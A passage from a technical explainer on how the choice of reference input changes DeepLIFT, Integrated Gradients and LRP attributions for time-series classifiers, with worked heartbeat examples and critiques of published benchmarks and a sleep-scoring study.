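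DeepLIFT has a similar problem when the network puts the reference in the same class as the window, because there is then little difference in output to divide among the inputs. So a good benchmark average for a zero reference may come entirely from the class that doesn't resemble zeros. Changing the constant can also change which class responds. For Integrated Gradients and ResNet on FordA, the adjusted score was 0.003 at a fill of 0, but −0.102 at −1, one standard deviation below the mean.

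### Synthetic data with known informative steps

One can avoid overwriting by training a network on artificial series with a feature inserted at a known place, then checking whether the highest attribution scores fall there.

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compare such a location score with the perturbation test. Each of their series has 150 steps of random noise plus one level shift, pulse, sine wave or trend. The two classes contain the same kind of feature but differ in its amplitude (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 steps). They explained the predictions with plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and occlusion, so this study doesn't test DeepLIFT or LRP either. They used zeros and noise as fills and did not compare references. The two kinds of score correlated only weakly and often disagreed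 about which class had the better attributions. In seven of the eight datasets, the location score was higher for the class with the stronger or longer feature.

The reference may be one reason for this pattern. Suppose a network scores the weaker class as 1.5 minus the height of the pulse. A series with a pulse of height 1 scores 0.5 and an empty series scores 1.5, so the pulse contributes −1 when the reference is all zeros. If every other step contributes nothing, the pulse ranks last, although it is what distinguishes the classes. When the reference is a series from the other class, with a pulse of height 2 and a score of −0.5, the same pulse contributes +1 and ranks first. A location score that sorts signed values would rate the first attribution as wrong and the second as right, although they differ only because they compare the series with different references.

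Synthetic data are still useful for testing a reference, because the experimenter generated the series and knows which parts are only background. They can check whether a recorded reference puts large scores on the background because of events in the recording itself. They can also check whether a reference makes the explanation miss important channels, as zeros did in the class-prototype experiment of Serramazza and colleagues. And they can run the network on the background alone to see how much the feature changed the output, a comparison that real data rarely allow.

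However, a high location score can result from the choice of reference alone. Suppose DeepLIFT's reference is the input's own background without the feature. All nonzero scores then fall on the feature, even if the network is untrained, so ranking by absolute score locates the feature perfectly.

A low location score can also be misleading. Šimić and colleagues point out that a network may need only part of the inserted feature, in which case an attribution that marks only that part is right. Turbé and colleagues add that a network may use information outside the feature. In their synthetic data, six channels have 500 steps each, and two of them each contain a 100-step wave. The network has to predict whether the two waves' frequencies add up to less than 60. It might be able to determine a frequency from part of a wave, so marking the whole wave isn't necessarily correct.

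### Why the right place doesn't mean the right sign or size

In the same data, we know where the waves are but not what sign a single reading's score should have, because a reading of 0.5 on a wave doesn't raise or lower the frequency by itself. Even in the simple pulse detector, knowing the location isn't enough to determine the sign. For the window (1, 3, 2), the scores against zeros and against the window's mean both rank the peak first, so both would get full marks for locating it. But the first reading counts as raising the output with one reference and lowering it with the other, and the peak's score differs by a factor of three.

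Turbé and colleagues also tested whether the sizes of the relevance scores are meaningful. They reasoned that if some time steps hold 60% of the positive relevance, overwriting them should lower the predicted probability 60% as much as overwriting all the steps with positive relevance. None of the six methods met this expectation consistently, and they conclude that the scores work more as a ranking than as shares of the prediction.

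That is a good reason not to read the scores as percentages of the prediction, but it doesn't show that DeepLIFT divided its own total wrongly. In the wear index, temperature gets 60% of the relevance when the reference is zeros. If the test replaces the inputs with their values in usual running, replacing temperature causes only 1 point of the 13-point fall, or 8%. The attribution is exact and the model is linear, so the mismatch comes entirely from using one reference for the attribution and another for the test. In a neural network, interactions between steps can add to the mismatch.

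Checking the signs and sizes of attributions requires knowing the function the network should have learned, as Higgs and colleagues did in their test with the Lorenz-63 equations. Even then, the correct signs and sizes depend on the reference.

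## How to choose, check and report a reference

Users can't determine from the benchmarks which reference is right, so they have to justify their choice. Some researchers argue for a neutral reference, some for one that matches the user's question, and some for an average over many references.

### The case for a neutral reference

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal. For a classifier, Mamalakis and colleagues summarize this advice as using an input for which the network assigns every class the same probability. The argument has three premises: a heatmap should show the evidence in the input; a reference with features of its own adds scores to the heatmap, as the recorded pulse at step 5 did; and a reference has no such features if the network assigns every class the same probability. If all three hold, attributions against a neutral reference depend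 only on the input.

The last premise is weak. A network can be undecided because an input has no features or because it contains equal evidence for several classes. A heartbeat halfway between normal and abnormal, for example, may be neutral and still have many features. Many different references can also be neutral. The pulse detector gave the same output for every flat series, but flat references of different heights produced different attributions. In forecasting, there are no classes to balance. Higgs and colleagues call the idea of a "null" state ambiguous for systems that change over time. They say the reference could be the long-term average for that day of the year, another forecast, or a parallel run of the same forecast from slightly different starting conditions, depending on the aim.

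One way to choose a reference is to add conditions until few candidates remain. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* does this for classifiers with two classes. The reference must lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5, and within the region that the training data cover. It should also be the boundary point closest to the input, because Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the reference to the input. If that line crosses the boundary again, the steep gradients at that crossing also enter the scores.

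### Searching for the decision boundary

The paper's search algorithm starts from a recording r and reads off p, the probability of class 1. It then picks a random training example t from the class that the network does not currently predict, and moves r toward it:

r ← r + |p − 0.5| × γᵏ × (t − r).

Here k counts the steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps shorter. At p = 0.9, the first step covers 40% of the distance to t. If this step overshoots the boundary and p falls to 0.3, the next target comes from class 1, and with γ = 1 the next step covers 20% of the distance. The search stops when p is close enough to 0.5. The user runs many such searches and takes the boundary point closest to the input.

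The paper proves that the line between two examples of opposite classes must cross the boundary, and that the step length is zero only on the boundary. These results don't guarantee that the search reaches the boundary. With γ = 0.5 and a single target, the steps cover at most 71% of the distance to the target in total, so the search can stall before reaching a boundary farther away. With γ = 1, the search can loop instead, as the paper notes for small sets of targets.

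The experiments used four artificial datasets: two with two features, one with three, and one with 2,500 simulated brain images. On the two-feature datasets, the search found the same boundary as SplineCAM, a program that computes it exactly in two dimensions. For the other two, the paper used a two-dimensional projection, in which the points found by the search lay between the classes. Integrated Gradients gave only positive scores when the reference was the nearest boundary point, but both positive and negative scores when the reference was distant or random.

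The paper counts the positive scores as a success, but they follow from the geometry. Take a linear class score s = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b, with the boundary at s = 0. The nearest boundary point lies in the direction of the weights, so the attribution of input i is

φᵢ = s × wᵢ² / Σw².

This is the w² rule from LRP. Squared weights can't be negative, so when s is positive, no input gets a negative attribution. For s = 2x₁ − x₂ and the input (3, 1), the attributions are (4, 1), although x₂ lowers the score. With zeros as the reference, they are (6, −1). The nearest boundary point and the w² rule also both depend on the inputs' units. The paper advises looking separately at the average gradient and the input's distance from the reference to recover the direction of an effect.

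The paper acknowledges that it tested only Integrated Gradients and only synthetic data. Its search also handles only two classes, and it includes no time series, where moving in a straight line toward another recording causes problems. For example, the midpoint between two windows whose heartbeats occur at different times has two half-height beats, so it can be a perfectly neutral reference without resembling a real heartbeat recording.

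### The case for asking a question first

Shrikumar et al. and Mamalakis et al. use an explanation to answer the question "Why is the output f(x) and not f(r)?", so choosing the reference r means choosing the question. People interested in different alternatives therefore need different references. Mamalakis et al. phrase each of their climate questions this way. For example, they ask which regions made the network predict 15.4 °C "as opposed to" 14.1 °C.

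This freedom is easy to abuse. With the wear index, someone who wanted to blame the heat could choose zeros as the reference, and someone who wanted to blame vibration could choose usual running. Users can limit this by writing down the question before they compute any scores, and by printing it with the heatmap so that readers can object to the comparison. Even then, a question rarely identifies one series, and thousands of recordings would fit "why not a normal heartbeat?", for example.

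### The case for averaging

If a thousand recordings suit the question equally well as references, the explanation shouldn't depend on which one the user happened to draw. Averaging the scores over many references reduces that dependence. Shrikumar and colleagues did this with shuffled DNA sequences, where no shuffle was a better choice than any other.

Averaging over a group of references still requires the user to choose the group, but a group is often easier to justify than a single series. A doctor's question may lead almost directly to "this patient's normal beats from the past hour", but not to a particular beat from 14:07. The spread of the scores should still be reported next to the average. Averaging over the whole training set out of habit doesn't solve the problem of choosing a reference, because the scores then explain the difference from an average output, which may interest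 nobody.

The arguments are therefore compatible if the analyst first chooses the question the explanation should answer. That question determines the group of references, and averaging over the group deals with the differences within it. Neutrality matters when the question is why the network reached any decision at all.

### Does one reference suffice for a classifier?

An invented heartbeat model with three classes can test the claim by Mamalakis and colleagues that a classifier needs only one reference, because its classes already supply the alternatives. A normal beat arrives on time and has a narrow spike. An atrial premature beat, which starts in the heart's upper chambers, arrives early but usually has a narrow spike. A ventricular premature beat starts in the lower chambers, arrives early and has a wide spike. Let E measure how early the beat is and W how wide its spike is, scaled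 so that typical beats of the three classes have (E, W) = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The model's scores are

- normal = 4 − 4E − 4W
- atrial = 4E − 4W
- ventricular = 4E + 4W − 4

The model gives each typical beat 4 points for its own class and 0 or less for the others. All three scores are 0 at (0.5, 0.5), so this is the neutral reference. When the model receives a typical ventricular beat, we can explain its choice between two classes by subtracting one class's attributions from the other's.

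| Question | Reference | Earliness | Width | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why ventricular and not atrial? | Neutral beat | 0 | +4 | 4 |
| Why ventricular and not normal? | Neutral beat | +4 | +4 | 8 |
| Why ventricular and not the average of the three classes? | Neutral beat | +1.33 | +2.67 | 4 |
| Why ventricular and not normal, like this patient's other beats? | The patient's usual beat (0, 0.8) | +8 | +1.6 | 9.6 |

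Using the neutral beat as the reference gives sensible answers to the first three questions. Only width separates ventricular from atrial beats, and both features separate ventricular from normal ones. Mamalakis and colleagues are right to this extent.

The last question concerns a patient with a conduction fault that makes all his spikes wide. The model still classifies his usual beats as normal. The new beat differs from them almost entirely in coming early, but the neutral reference gives earliness and width equal credit. Changing the pair of classes can't fix this, because the pair is the same as in the second question. One reference is therefore enough for questions about how the classes differ, but not about how this recording differs from others.

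The model is also linear, which favors the claim. In a neural network, the slopes between a half-early, half-wide beat and a ventricular beat may differ from those between a real atrial beat and a ventricular beat. We might then need an atrial beat as the reference even for the first question.

### One heartbeat, step by step

The following example illustrates a complete procedure, using an invented patient, network and numbers. A portable monitor records one channel of heart signal from a man whose heartbeats always produce wide spikes. A neural network with the same three classes labels one beat as ventricular, and his cardiologist wants to know why.

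The first step is to write the question in the form "why this output and not that one?" The cardiologist knows what a ventricular beat looks like in general, so she asks why the network didn't classify this beat as normal, like the patient's other beats. Her question determines both the reference and the output to explain, which is the ventricular score minus the normal score, taken before the softmax. For a forecast, the question would name a quantity, such as why the network predicts 41,000 MW and not yesterday's 38,500 MW.

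The next step is to find references that match the question. In this example, these are the patient's own normal beats from the same hour. Each window runs from 1 second before a spike to 0.6 seconds after it, so the spikes line up. The previous beat came 0.8 seconds earlier in the references but only 0.5 seconds earlier in the flagged window. Stretching the references until these earlier beats also line up would be a mistake, because it would remove the shorter interval that makes the flagged beat premature.

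The user then runs the network on every reference. It labels two of the 22 candidates as ventricular. The question is about beats that the network classifies as normal, so the user should remove these two, report the removal, and show both beats to the cardiologist. If she considers them normal, the network has misclassified them. The user can also check whether the references' outputs differ from the flagged beat's. If they were nearly the same, there would be little to explain, and the scores would mostly cancel.

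The references should also resemble the network's training data. Real recordings can fail this check if they come from another device, went through a different filter or were made with a loose electrode. For a constructed reference, one can compare its distance to the nearest training window with the usual distance between training windows. Plotting it next to a few real windows reveals many problems that the distance misses, such as an impossible jump. Higgs and colleagues warn that, in Integrated Gradients, the line between two realistic states can pass through unrealistic ones. In this case, the halfway point has two half-height beats before the spike, at 0.8 and 0.5 seconds. DeepLIFT doesn't run the network on such mixtures, so the user chooses DeepLIFT.

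The next step is to compute the attributions for two or three groups of references that all fit the question, with several recordings in each. The second group could be the patient's normal beats from the previous night, and the third could be normal beats from other patients with the same conduction fault. Zeros don't belong in this comparison because using them changes the question, so a different result wouldn't show whether the explanation is stable. The table gives the average scores against 20 recordings from each group, summed within each of four segments of the window.

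| Segment | Same hour | Previous night | Similar patients | Positive scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous beat (−1.0 to −0.3 s) | +5.1 | +4.8 | +4.5 | 60 of 60 |
| Just before the spike (−0.3 to −0.1 s) | +2.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 | 57 of 60 |
| Spike (−0.1 to +0.1 s) | +0.9 | −0.3 | +1.8 | 34 of 60 |
| After the spike (+0.1 to +0.6 s) | +0.7 | +2.1 | +0.5 | 49 of 60 |
| Sum | 9.0 | 8.6 | 9.4 | |

Segments make the result easier to read because a shift in the previous beat affects the scores in two places. DeepLIFT gives scores at −0.8 seconds, where only the references have a beat, and at −0.5 seconds, where only the flagged window has one. Neither score means much alone, but together they measure the effect of the shift. The user should also choose the segments in advance, since moving their edges can change the ranking.

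The last step is to keep only the findings that hold for every group. The previous beat always ranks first, with a positive score. The stretch just before the spike has a positive average in every group, but it doesn't always rank second. Against references from the previous night, it trails the segment after the spike by 0.1 points. If that gap has a standard deviation of 1.2 points across references, its standard error with 20 references is 0.27, so another draw could easily reverse the order. The spike's average changes sign between groups, so the user shouldn't tell the cardiologist that its shape counted for or against a ventricular beat.

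The scores show that the stretch around the previous beat mattered, but they don't directly show that the beat's timing did. To test the timing, the user can take one of the patient's normal windows, move the previous beat from −0.8 to −0.5 seconds, and rerun the network. If the ventricular score hardly rises relative to the normal score, the network may be responding to the shape of the previous beat instead.

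A report on the case could then look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Why ventricular and not normal, like this patient's other beats? Written before computing any scores |
| Output explained | Ventricular score minus normal score, before the softmax; 5.0 for this beat |
| References | 20 normal beats from each of three groups, aligned on the spike; 2 candidates removed because the network called them ventricular |
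| Average output on the references | −4.0 (same hour), −3.6 (previous night), −4.4 (similar patients) |
| Preprocessing | Same filter for all windows; voltages divided by one fixed constant |
| Method | DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule; software and version; largest gap between the scores' sum and the difference in output |
| Held for all references | The previous beat contributed most, and toward "ventricular" |
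| Changed with the reference | The sign of the spike's score; the order of the other segments |

The heatmap should appear with at least one reference plotted under the input. Otherwise the cardiologist can't see why there is a score at −0.8 seconds, where the flagged window is flat.

### The same case with LRP

An LRP user can explain the same difference between two class scores but can't use the patient's normal beats as references. LRP-0 would measure each voltage from zero. Which voltage zero represents depends on the preprocessing, so the report must state how the user centered and scaled the data.

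The user can bring LRP-0 closer to answering the cardiologist's question by subtracting the patient's average normal beat r from every window and adding Σ wᵢrᵢ to the bias of each neuron in the first layer. The network's outputs stay the same, but a voltage equal to the patient's usual one gets zero relevance. If the first layer is convolutional, each position needs its own bias because r varies over time. As before, the scores won't generally add up to f(x) − f(r).

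The report should also list the rule for each layer, the values of ε and γ, and how biases were treated. Higgs and colleagues say that users should justify each layer's rule by the scientific goal. They suggest that rules favoring positive contributions may suit a search for what drives a heat wave but can distort the balance between opposing effects in a forecast. In the heartbeat case, the cardiologist would also want to know what counted against a ventricular beat, which rules out α1β0. Running a second suitable rule replaces the check with a second group of references, and again the conclusion should include only findings that hold under both rules.

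### A noise reference in a study of sleep

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) shows how researchers choose a reference under practical constraints. In the study, eight professional scorers marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. A neural network suggested where arousals began. In some phases, the scorers also saw DeepLIFT explanations, which marked the important moments in the ten highest-ranked channels.

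Kraft and colleagues used random Gaussian noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 as the reference, for three reasons. It is hard to define a missing feature in a time series. They were not looking for new biological markers of arousal, so they could tolerate some artifacts. They could also see whether the scorers noticed when an explanation was unfaithful to the network.

They deserve credit for stating the reference and admitting that it might cause artifacts in some channels, since several of the benchmarks state no reference. But the noise fits their data badly. They rescaled the channels derived from the raw signals to a range from 0 to 1, and about 66% of values drawn from this noise fall outside that range. If the software drew each value independently, the reference for a breathing belt, sampled at 256 readings per second, would also change at random with every reading,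 while a real breath takes several seconds. The network's output for such an input may be arbitrary.

Summed over many events, the most important channels were the breathing belt on the abdomen, the pulse and the breathing belt on the chest. But under the official scoring rules, an arousal must be visible in the brain recording. One scorer remarked that the AI used very different data from what a human scorer normally looks at, and another wanted it to pay more attention to the brain signals. The network may really rely on breathing and pulse, or the noise reference may have made these channels look more important than they are. Repeating the ranking with a realistic reference would help to distinguish these explanations.

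Kraft and colleagues compared DeepLIFT with GradientSHAP, a related method that averages gradients at random points between the input and its references. For one randomly chosen event, the two methods' rankings of the channels had a correlation of 0.93, although their scores over time agreed only weakly in most channels. They conclude that this result supports their choice of DeepLIFT. It can't support their choice of noise as the reference, because both methods used the same references and could share the same artifacts.

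Testing their argument about unfaithful explanations would require explanations known to be wrong, and none of the study's phases included any. The scorers rated the explanations 8.5 out of 10 for plausibility, and all eight found them completely understandable. If the noise caused artifacts, these ratings suggest that the scorers mostly missed them, but the study can't confirm this. When scorers used the AI to check their own work, the more transparent version improved their event-level performance by about 30% over the version without explanations. The transparent version also displayed the network's confidence, its decision threshold and the most likely onset, so the improvement doesn't show that the DeepLIFT heatmaps were right.

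A scorer reviewing a suggested arousal probably wants to know why the network marked this moment and not the quiet sleep a few minutes earlier. A reference suited to that question would keep the patient's recording but replace the minute around the event, in every channel, with undisturbed sleep from the same night and sleep stage. Repeating this with several undisturbed minutes would show how much the attribution scores depend on the one chosen, and blending the edges would avoid sudden jumps in the signal. Everything outside the replaced minute would score zero, which suits a display that shows only 60 seconds.
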